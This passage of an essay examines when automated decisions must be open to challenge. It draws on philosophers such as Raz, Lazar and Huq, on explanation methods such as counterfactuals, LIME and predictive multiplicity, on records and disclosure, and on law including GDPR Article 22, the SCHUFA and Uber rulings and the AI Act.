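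Some philosophers doubt that accuracy is enough for authority. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a slogan from a reply to Raz: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A preemptive reason is one that replaces a person's own reasons, as Raz thinks an authority's instructions do. On this view, authority over people includes the right to hold them to account if they disobey, and good judgement alone doesn't give anyone that right. A friend with an excellent investment record can't demand that people follow her advice, even if they would be foolish to ignore it.

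Even Raz's account leaves room for corrections. In his example, two people who take their dispute to an arbitrator should accept the decision even if they think it is mistaken, but they may disregard it if the arbitrator was drunk or bribed, or if important new evidence turns up. Raz also distinguishes large mistakes from clear ones. The total of a long column of figures could be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, while a tiny error might be obvious at a glance. He leaves open whether clearly mistaken instructions are binding, but observes that people can spot such mistakes without redoing all of the authority's reasoning.

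Counting the tenant's tax refund is a clear mistake in this sense, because the clerk can spot it from the tenant's letter and the rules. If clerks corrected only mistakes like this, the council would probably make fewer than 100 errors. Following the software except in these cases would then serve people's reasons better than always following it, so the service conception supports allowing the exception.

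People also need a way to know whether a system is accurate. Lazar considers the objection that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. He replies that researchers can test treatments in trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Many automated decisions, such as those based on defendants' risk scores, lack these advantages.

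### A right to a better machine

Huq has made one of the most detailed cases against a general right to a human decision. He is writing about governments that use machine learning to make many similar decisions, with enough past cases to learn from. He excludes questions that are about causes or have a moral element, which he thinks these systems can't handle. He argues that, since people design and train every system, a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to have someone step in after the system has classified a particular person.

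He then considers what this would achieve. It might not respect the person's dignity, as some people think it would, because having a stranger inspect your failings and quickly rank you can be humiliating, and a machine might be easier to face. Other people may hope for mercy, which officials may grant but no one can claim as a right. Huq thinks human review will often increase errors, even when its purpose is to reduce them.

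Huq tests this on Catherine Taylor, the woman whose background report contained someone else's drug charge. An automated check also blocked her application for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was found only because one person took the trouble to investigate. Her case seems to support a right to human review, but Huq also imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system has correctly refused and who appeal anyway. Some will win by lying, and each win could take a benefit away from someone who needs it. People with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deserved low grades and persuade fallible reviewers to raise them.

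He also objects that many laws list in advance the facts that matter, so new reasons from the applicant are irrelevant. And if a system keeps missing something important, he argues, officials should improve the system, because fixing cases one at a time may delay a repair that would help everyone. He therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data and that meets common industry standards. He leaves for later work exactly how such a system should satisfy due process, privacy and equality requirements.

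Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that the failings of human judgement don't justify automation. In their view, algorithms aren't ready to make decisions about people, which involve moral and emotional considerations, and relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of those decisions. But they also think that people often do a poor job of reviewing an algorithm's output. If both points are correct, adding a reviewer to a bad system may not fix it, and sometimes the council should not automate at all.

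Huq's argument is strong against letting officials reconsider every result from scratch, but weaker when the mistake is in the record. A law that lists the relevant facts makes Taylor's life story irrelevant, but it doesn't justify judging her by another woman's criminal charge. Huq acknowledges that agencies may have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected.

He also argues that an error doesn't by itself wrong anyone, since courts convict people "beyond a reasonable doubt" and so accept that some of them will be innocent. But accepting that risk is different from upholding a conviction known to be wrong. A court doesn't know which of the people it convicts are innocent. If the police later find that they arrested the wrong Catherine Taylor, the court can't keep her in prison on the grounds that its overall error rate is low. Nor can a housing office use that reason to uphold a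 decision when it knows it has the wrong woman's record.

Huq does not defend systems that nobody can change, either. He wants courts to be able to enforce the right to a well-calibrated decision, and he supports audits and other systemic review. He suggests that a political system can provide for correction without having a human decide each case. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq also sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are "irremediable in a way that human errors are not". The council's arrangement makes machine errors irremediable, at least for the tenant.

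### Is publicity enough?

Perhaps the council could do without remedies if it made its decisions completely open. The philosophers who care most about explanation might seem to support this. Lazar argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, so reasonably competent citizens must be able to tell whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Citizens need to know which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it, but they don't need to understand every technical detail of the model. He thinks these explanations are owed primarily to the political community as a whole, so the council need not explain every refusal unless someone asks.

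However, Lazar's conditions include limits on power, fair procedures and a means of challenge as well as publicity. Explanations help people check whether the council meets these conditions, but they can't make up for failing one. If nobody could challenge anything the council did, a full and honest explanation would let residents see that its power was illegitimate.

A related account of publicity starts from Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, which holds that people must be able to see that institutions treat them as equals, because they disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests. Theorists who apply this to public offices and courts think officials should base each decision on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and should make those reasons accessible. For example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speeding, but not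 because people who drive her model of car tend to speed. Machine learning often relies on statistical connections like the one between car model and speeding, in ways that are hard to inspect.

These theorists think public bodies can legitimately use machine learning if they do so within institutions that are themselves public and based on reasons. The authorities must give accessible reasons for adopting the system, and they must keep machine learning out of the bodies that hear appeals. The theorists describe this institutional setting as both necessary and sufficient for legitimacy. It includes an appeal process, so they aren't claiming that an explanation is sufficient without one.

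Other philosophers think a government could be legitimate even if ordinary people had no way of knowing it, so they deny that legitimacy requires explanation. If they are right, Lazar demands too much. Their view wouldn't help a council that offers explanations instead of remedies, because it makes explanations less important to legitimacy.

### Changing the rule instead of the decision

The main reply to the examples in favour of unchangeable decisions is that much around those decisions can still be changed. Nobody may override the result of the draw for flats, but the council can use a different method next year. Nobody may excuse a person from the pension age, but parliament can lower it, and an office can correct a wrong date of birth in its files. On this view, legitimacy requires that someone can repeal the rule and someone can correct the facts, but not that anyone can set aside a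 result because they dislike it.

The reply works well for the lottery. Repealing the rule won't give the losing families a flat this year, but they have no right to one if the draw was fair. Somebody must be able to rerun an unfair draw, though. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled and reran its annual visa lottery after a programming error caused most of the winners to be selected from the first two days of applications. People who had already learned that they had won lost their places.

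Few people think Germany's constitution is illegitimate for forbidding amendments that would affect its guarantee of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. But that ban helps protect citizens' control over the rest of the law, while a permanent formula for housing benefit would take some of that control away.

Taxes are a better test of the idea that facts must be open to correction. Suppose the law charges 20% of any income above £12,000, and no official may reduce the bill out of sympathy. Someone who earns £13,000 owes £200. If her employer mistakenly reports £31,000, the formula correctly calculates a bill of £3,800 from that figure, but parliament authorised a tax on what people actually earn. The formula is acceptable only if she can get the figure corrected and someone can revise her bill. The tax therefore counts against the override version but supports the challenge version.

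The line between correcting facts and overriding a decision is not always clear. In the tenant's case, everyone agrees she received £180, but there is a dispute about whether it counts as income. Someone has to be able to correct how the council applies its rules, as well as the facts it applies them to.

Machine learning makes this harder still. If the council ranks applicants for flats by a score that predicts whether they will fall behind on the rent, the score could misjudge an applicant even when every fact in her file is correct, and she would have no separate rule to show that it is wrong. Retraining the model would help future applicants, but the only way to help her now might be to let someone weigh other evidence and depart from the score. The reply then no longer avoids the override version, unless the council treats the score as one piece of evidence from the beginning, which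 seems the better choice for decisions as important as housing.

Repeal is least useful when a decision does damage that nobody can undo. If the tenant loses her home while councillors spend a year amending the rules, the amendment will protect other people but not her. Back payments may make up for a late benefit, but not for an execution or for deporting someone to a country where she is killed. Revising such a decision afterwards can't help the person affected, so someone has to be able to pause it before it takes effect, for long enough to check the facts and hear her objections.

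Even then, a pause can't be necessary in every case. A donated heart lasts only a few hours outside the body, so doctors who allocate hearts by formula may have no time to hear from the patient who comes second. Nobody can reverse the decision after the transplant, but it can still be legitimate if the doctors checked the patients' records beforehand and can change the formula for future cases. The council can't use the same excuse, because it would lose very little by waiting a week for a clerk to look at the tenant's payslips.

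## What can explanations, disclosures and reports achieve on their own?

The council could list every payment in the tenant's letter because its software applied a written rule. A bank that scores loan applicants with machine learning may have no such rule to quote, because its model might combine hundreds of facts in a way that nobody chose. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining a result without examining the model's inner workings.

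Suppose Nadia asks her bank for £12,000. The bank lends only if its model puts the probability of repayment above 0.70, and the model gives her 0.66. (All the numbers in her case are invented.)

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an applicant's details that would have changed the result. For Nadia, it might be that the bank would have approved a loan of £10,000, because the model would then have given 0.71. Software usually finds the explanation by trying altered versions of her application and picking a small change that reverses the result.

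A feature-based explanation describes how much each fact about Nadia raised or lowered her score. One popular method, LIME, generates many made-up applicants who resemble her, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those scores. The formula might show that every extra £1,000 she asks for lowers her score by about 0.025, and that a missed credit-card payment lowers it by about 0.08. These figures are approximate and hold only for people whose details are close to hers.

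### Changing yourself or changing the decision

Nadia can use these explanations for recourse, accepting that 0.66 is a fair score and successfully asking for £10,000 instead. Or she can use them to contest the decision, arguing that she would repay £12,000 and that the bank has misjudged her. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two uses call for different information. Advice on recourse should mention things a person can change, but the facts most useful for contesting a decision are often ones she can't, such as her race or age.

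An explanation meant for recourse can be accurate and still mislead someone who received a wrong decision. If the missed payment on Nadia's file belongs to another customer, the advice to borrow £10,000 would work, but she would get £2,000 less than she should have, and the false entry would still be on her file when she next applied for credit. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a refused applicant in this position. To contest the decision, the applicant would need to verify her data, test whether changes alter the outcome and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, but a statement of reasons doesn't let her do any of these.

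### Three meanings of a correct decision

Contesting a decision means claiming that it is incorrect, but "incorrect" can mean several things. The most careful attempt to separate them is by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. In their notation, y is 1 if Nadia would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. Her true details are x, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those details would repay. The threshold, here 0.70, is τ. The bank knows neither y nor p(x). It has a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and a record of her details, x̃, which may contain mistakes. This gives three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

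- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The bank lends to Nadia if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank lends if her true details justify the risk.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank lends if its model, run on its records, gives a high enough score.

"Normatively" here refers only to the bank's own principle of lending to people who will repay, not to normative legitimacy.

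The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the records are wrong or the model estimates badly. Even an epistemically correct decision can be normatively incorrect, because an applicant's details don't determine whether she will repay. Suppose the estimate that Nadia has a 0.66 probability of repaying is exactly right. Of every 100 applicants like her, 66 would repay, but the bank turns all 100 away. It does this knowingly, since the threshold sets how much risk it will accept. Most of these refusals are normatively incorrect, but nobody can tell at the time which ones.

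Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the errors that a person might be able to show:

| Level, strongest first | What has gone wrong | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refuses someone who would repay | Further evidence that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refuses someone whose true details put her above the threshold | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
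| "Somewhere" contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for someone with similar details | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model gives the wrong probability for someone with similar details | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

At each level, Nadia holds the bank to its own standards. She argues that it has misapplied its policy to her, not that 0.70 is too strict. The paper regards this as an advantage because most such disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a bank that is sincere about its policy should concede when she has the evidence.

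### An error somewhere nearby

Many scholars expected explanations to do more than the table suggests. They hoped that a person would compare an explanation with common sense and discover a mistake. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues used a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applications to train a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. They then looked for counterfactuals, changes to an application that would have turned a refusal into an approval. One refused applicant had asked for 1,344, and the tree would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more improved his chances.

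This looks absurd, and it reveals a fault in the model. The tree was deliberately poor. It was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks, so approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate. But this fault doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision and get different ones, one decision is a mistake, and it may be the approval.

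The paper proves this point with a simple artificial model, whose numbers are slightly changed here to make it easier to follow. The approval threshold is 0.50. One applicant has a true repayment probability of 0.20, and the model estimates 0.40 and correctly refuses him. A very similar applicant has a true probability of 0.26, but the model estimates 0.52 and approves him. The first applicant's counterfactual exposes a real error, but the error benefits the second applicant.

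LIME proves even less. Suppose the model's scores fall from 0.90 to 0.70 over a range in which the true probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65. LIME would reveal that the trend is backwards, but every applicant in the range is above 0.50 on both measures and so gets the correct decision. A third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's result for similar people. It can reveal that the model conflicts with a belief such as "anyone with savings like these should get the loan", but the person the model misjudges may again be someone else.

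All of this assumes the rule of thumb is sound, and it may not be. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income can be a sign of irregular earnings. Most models make mistakes on some cases close to any given person's, so finding such a mistake gives Nadia little reason to expect that her own refusal was wrong.

### Evidence that should change the decision

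Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence warrant reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data were incorrect. Suppose Nadia sees her file, notices the missed payment and shows that it belongs to a customer with the same name. The bank removes it and reruns the model, which now gives her 0.74, above the threshold. The argument for reversal assumes that the model gives the right decision when it has the right data. The bank could reject that assumption only by doubting the model it relied on to refuse her.

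For this to work, people have to see the data the bank used. The paper also recommends "what-if" access, which would let applicants run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. Nadia could then find out that the missed payment was decisive before spending weeks getting it corrected.

The second kind of evidence applies even if the missed payment was real and everything on Nadia's file is accurate. Training a model involves many choices that have little effect on its overall accuracy, such as which random numbers the process starts from. The bank could train the model ten times, varying these choices, and get ten models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

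If five of the ten models would approve Nadia, then half of them are wrong about her, whatever the correct decision is. If the bank should approve her, the five that refuse are wrong, and if it should refuse her, the five that approve are wrong. More generally, the proportion of models that are wrong about a person must be at least as large as the smaller of the two camps:

estimated lower bound = min(share of models that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5

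The formula describes a model picked at random from those the bank could have trained, before anyone knows what that model decides. It doesn't establish a 50% chance that Nadia's refusal was wrong. If nine of the ten models refuse her, for example, the lower bound is 0.1 whether the nine are right or the other one is, so it doesn't show how likely her refusal is to be correct.

An even split does show that the bank's process does no better than a coin toss in her case, which undermines any claim that the data gave the bank a reason to refuse her. But it doesn't show that she should get the loan, because approving her on the strength of the other five models would be just as arbitrary. So "warranting reversal" seems too strong for this kind of evidence. It would be better to look for information that the models lack, or to average the ten scores. Who should benefit from any remaining doubt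 depends on the stakes. A school should surely not punish a student when its models split evenly over whether she cheated, whereas a bank with a threshold of 0.70 has already decided to refuse people it is unsure about.

The estimate also depends on how the bank picks the models. Freiesleben and colleagues say the bank should sample them at random and without regard to the applicant, since otherwise it could choose ten that happen to agree. Ten is also a very small sample, which tends to understate the disagreement.

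The third kind is overruling evidence, which concerns facts the model never considered. Nadia might have a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month, while the model considers only her current salary. The paper proves that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker draws the best possible predictions from it. That condition is hard to meet here because the bank has no model of what a signed contract is worth. Nadia has to argue for its importance, and somebody has to judge her argument. Overruling evidence may also not exist. If Nadia is going to repay the loan by winning the lottery, she has no way to prove that to the bank today.

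Providing all this would be expensive. The bank would have to train extra models, answer submissions and risk exposing business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little to people who can't obtain the evidence they need, and that a decision-maker who can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. (They also argue that European law already entitles people to much of this evidence, which is a separate matter from whether it would help.)

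### A lower bar for explanations

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but less so, partly because they require an explanation to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the advice to ask for 38 more might be quite useful, since it would make a sensible loan officer want to look at the file.

The grounds for challenging a decision can also be moral, though Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set these aside. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled jobs. To argue that the tests had kept him from getting work, he needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to connect his score to his illness and show, using reports from earlier jobs, that the illness didn't affect his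 work. But if a rejected applicant learned that she would have got an interview had she been white, that alone might be enough. The objection that the error may lie with somebody else doesn't apply here, because her complaint is that the decision depended on her race, and the counterfactual shows that it did.

Another of their examples is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model predicts to be at high risk of chronic fatigue. He is told that the model would not have made this prediction if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his diagnosis overruling evidence. The explanation doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but it helps him see which fact to bring up. Explanations rarely prove an error, but they can help people who know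 enough about the subject work out where to look for proof, and this is probably the best argument for them.

The two papers largely agree about mistakes in the data. A counterfactual could alert Nadia to the missed payment recorded in error, but only if it happened to mention missed payments. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable.

They differ more over whether operators and the people they make decisions about want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that applicants and lenders both want loans to go to people who will repay, and leave hostile cases for later work. Huang and Grote expect conflict, because an operator that helps people find its errors may lose their trust or have to pay them damages. Many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, so an operator can pick the most convenient one. Other philosophers call this "explanation hacking".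 For example, a bank could truthfully advise Nadia to borrow less without mentioning that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

Requiring operators to send every relevant counterfactual isn't practical, because there can be too many. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Checking for discrimination therefore means testing changes to combinations of characteristics as well as to single ones. With three characteristics there are 7 possible changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic can change in only one way.

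Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves, with help from case workers who know the system and the law. This is close to what-if access, so the two papers recommend much the same thing. The number of queries would have to be limited, because enough results would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Neither paper tested its proposals on real applicants. Nadia's score also stays at 0.66, however good her evidence is, until somebody at the bank agrees to run the model again.

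### Documents about the whole system

Some faults can't be seen in any single case, however well the operator explains it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, point out that discrimination may show up only when someone examines a system's users as a whole. They also doubt that individuals can be relied on to find it. European law already let people request the data that organisations held about them, but it was mostly journalists and insiders who used this right effectively. Even a successful challenge often comes too late to help the person who brings it.

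Disclosure aims to deal with this by informing people other than the person affected. The main kinds are useful in different ways:

| Document | What a court can do with it | What a journalist can do with it | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software makes the decision | Check that the operator told people, where the law requires it | Find people who know that a system judged them | Identify operators that give no notice |
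| Public register of systems | Establish which system a case is about | Find other agencies that use the same product | Choose which systems to inspect |
| Impact assessment, written before launch | Compare the risks the operator foresaw with what it did about them | Report warnings that the operator ignored | Ask for changes before anyone is harmed |
| Audit of a system's results | Treat error or refusal rates as evidence of a pattern | Publish the pattern | Investigate, and order a correction if it has the power |
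| Record of one decision | Test the decision against the reasons behind it | Check one person's story | Rerun a sample of decisions |

In the tenant's case, a local reporter could learn from a register entry that the council uses software for housing claims and which contractor supplied it. An audit might then find that the software refuses far more people with tax refunds than without. Nobody could have discovered that from the tenant's letter, which describes only one claim. But she would still get no help with her rent unless somebody with the power to change the decision acted on the register entry or the audit.

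Disclosure also fails when nobody can observe enough of the system. In one British general election campaign, political parties targeted adverts at particular voters on social media, and outsiders couldn't tell which adverts were in circulation or how many there were. Volunteers installed a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe to collect the adverts they saw, but Edwards and Veale note that the resulting count was partial and unrepresentative.

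A model card is a short document that describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a datasheet does something similar for the data used to train it. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) observe that these documents are for the people who build and use models and datasets, not for the people whom the models judge. They propose adding the reasons for important design choices, such as why the developers picked one source of data and whom it might leave out. That could help the tenant object to the council using the software at all, which a list of her payments can't do. However, they acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to test whether such explanations help people challenge anything.

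### What a record has to preserve

A challenge to a past decision depends on what the operator kept. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that to check whether a system followed the relevant rules, a reviewer needs its inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the software that made the decision. The version matters because a model that keeps learning may treat the same person differently in March than in January.

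Their main example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised some fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline at first told Germany's competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously, which the authority considered irrelevant. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that the cheaper seats had already sold out and that its price ranges were comparable to those of earlier years. To settle these two points, the authority needed to know what the airline had charged and when each group of seats had sold out. An account of how the algorithm worked would not have provided that information.

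*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a more general standard. A reader with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't establish, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. Some are familiar, such as who decided and under which rule. Operators easily forget others, such as what has to stay true for the decision to hold and where to send an objection. The tenant's letter handles the familiar questions well, but it gives no address for objections because none exists.

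A record therefore makes a challenge possible without creating a right to one. Brandes calls a sufficient record a precondition for contesting a decision, since nobody can dispute a rule or an input that the operator never wrote down. Other rules determine whether anyone must hear the challenge. American courts, for instance, judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons it produces later. That makes the record extremely valuable in court, but only to someone who can get there. Access to the system may not be enough either. *Beyond Explanation* reports six cases involving online platforms in which the algorithm received full scrutiny, and all six failed on points of legal doctrine.

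A record can also be complete and false. Brandes wrote a record of an invented decision in which one reviewer had disagreed, then altered it so that the reviewers appeared unanimous. The altered version passed every automatic check, and someone could discover the falsehood only by comparing it with a log that the decision-maker hadn't written. He also constructed a record that, like the tenant's letter, honestly described a decision that misapplied its own rule. This record passed the checks too, but a reader could find the mistake by following the reasoning.

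### Empty and reassuring explanations

Real records often fall far short of this standard. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove or restrict content must give reasons, and they send a version of each statement to a public database that holds billions of them. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. All named the platform and described the restriction, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked that explanation. One statement had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts of the case. In another, the platform acknowledged that it had entered the decision date as the content's date so that the form would upload.

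None of the 25 explained where to appeal, but the users may still have been told, because the law requires platforms to include that information in the statement they send to the user, and the public form has no field for it. The sample is also tiny and nearly all from one day, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. Still, it is hard to dispute that a field containing the word "empty" explains nothing, and a count of completed forms would include the form it appears in.

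A full explanation can also mislead people, by making them more confident without making them better at finding mistakes. The most direct evidence is an online experiment reported in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025), which tested whether different kinds of explanation help consumers judge credit decisions. Some of the decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), participants welcomed extra information about the algorithm and felt more confident about disagreeing with it, but their performance didn't always improve. A summary from an Australian finance industry body, AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, reports that listing the data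 the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data, although it helped them challenge flawed logic.

That result is awkward for the advice to show people their files, since a list of data seems the obvious way to reveal a wrong entry. It doesn't refute the advice. Nadia knows whether she missed a payment and has a loan at stake, so she may read her own file more carefully than someone taking part in an experiment. But it does suggest that a bank should ask her to confirm each important entry instead of sending her a long list, and should test whether people then find the errors. Asking them whether they found the explanation helpful would not reveal this. (Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer is a different question, with its own research.)

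Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people the illusion of a remedy. They compare it with consent to the use of personal data online, which was once a real protection but has become a formality that mostly serves companies, because hardly anyone reads the policies and nobody can negotiate them. Explanations could also become a formality if operators treat sending them as the end of their duty. A bank that receives fewer complaints after it starts explaining its decisions in friendly, detailed letters might conclude that the decisions have improved, when its customers have only become less likely to notice the mistakes.

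## Which powers to intervene does the law require?

The arrangement at the tenant's council would be unlawful in England. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A clerk who can only read the letter back to the tenant can't provide that intervention. In England, people who claim housing benefit can also appeal to an independent tribunal.

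Parliament could repeal all of these requirements, which would make the council's arrangement legal but not necessarily legitimate. The law is still worth studying here because legislators have had to decide who may change an automated decision, when, and at whose expense, and they have reached quite different answers.

### Challenging a decision afterwards

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing her credit. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, she has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Where they rely on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to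 express her point of view and to contest the decision. They normally have a month to respond to her request.

When a law authorises automated decisions, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice read those measures as including at least the same three rights. A national parliament can therefore allow full automation, but it can't remove the means of challenging the results.

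Article 22 doesn't specify what the person who intervenes must be able to do. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the affected person. However, the reviewer may work for the organisation that made the decision, so a bank can meet the requirement with its own staff. Abiri would not regard this as an impartial second look.

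In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, while keeping the right to contest those decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later reported that the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to have dropped the change from an early draft. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt one, so the current text still applies.

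Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority to automate most significant decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must now let people contest any significant automated decision. Parliament evidently thought it could allow more automation without weakening people's right to challenge the results.

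The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms remove posts automatically, but they must offer a free complaints system and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on complaints. If a complaint shows that a removal was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

### When does a person really take part?

Most of these rights apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. An organisation can therefore avoid them by adding a person to the process, and courts have had to decide when that person's involvement counts as meaningful.

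Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company argued that Article 22 didn't apply because a specialist team in Kraków had made the final decisions, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the staff's contribution was little more than "a purely symbolic act", and noted that they hadn't spoken to the drivers. On the same day it also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software gave drivers a fraud-probability score and an earnings profile that affected the work they received.

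The Uber ruling shows that a formal power to disagree with the software is not enough. An organisation can't just point to its reviewers' job descriptions; it needs evidence of what they did with that power in the case at hand.

The SCHUFA case concerned a different way of avoiding Article 22, dividing a decision between two companies. A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA declined to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it had made no decision, since the bank was still free to lend to her. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the customer couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank hadn't calculated the score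 and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

This closes a gap, but the remedy is awkward. SCHUFA's staff can correct her score but can't grant the loan, so she may have to contest the score with SCHUFA and then apply again to a lender. She can also contest the bank's refusal if it was automatic, but she can't use Article 22 against the bank if a loan officer refused her after properly considering her finances.

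California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the first requirement, that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the remaining requirements, that the reviewer must analyse the output together with other information and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

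The British legislation gives less detail. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement to be meaningful or not. These could give organisations useful certainty, but could also let a minister approve the sort of token check that the Amsterdam court rejected.

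All these tests require authority, but none treats it as sufficient. If California's test applied to councils, a clerk who could change the tenant's refusal but didn't know that the benefit rules exclude tax refunds would fail it. An expert who spotted the mistake but had no power to correct it would also fail.

### Explanations as a way to contest

European law increasingly treats an explanation as necessary for challenging a decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to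 her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand either.

The Court reasoned that without an intelligible explanation, she couldn't effectively use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her point of view and contest the decision. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A national law can't deny her access in every case that involves a trade secret.

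The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can prove little about a particular decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed. But Article 15 also entitles the customer to a copy of her personal data, and another article lets her have inaccurate data corrected.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs. The affected person may ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the decision with the system's help, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. But Article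 86 gives her no right to have the decision changed or even reviewed. She has to seek a remedy elsewhere, perhaps in the GDPR, employment law or the courts.

For decades, American credit law has given applicants a right to reasons for a refusal without a right to a new decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons if the applicant asks, and often gives them without being asked. The Act gives her no right to make the lender reconsider. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute an error in her credit file, and the agency that holds the file must investigate, usually within 30 days. A correction doesn't reopen the refusal, though she can usually apply to another lender.

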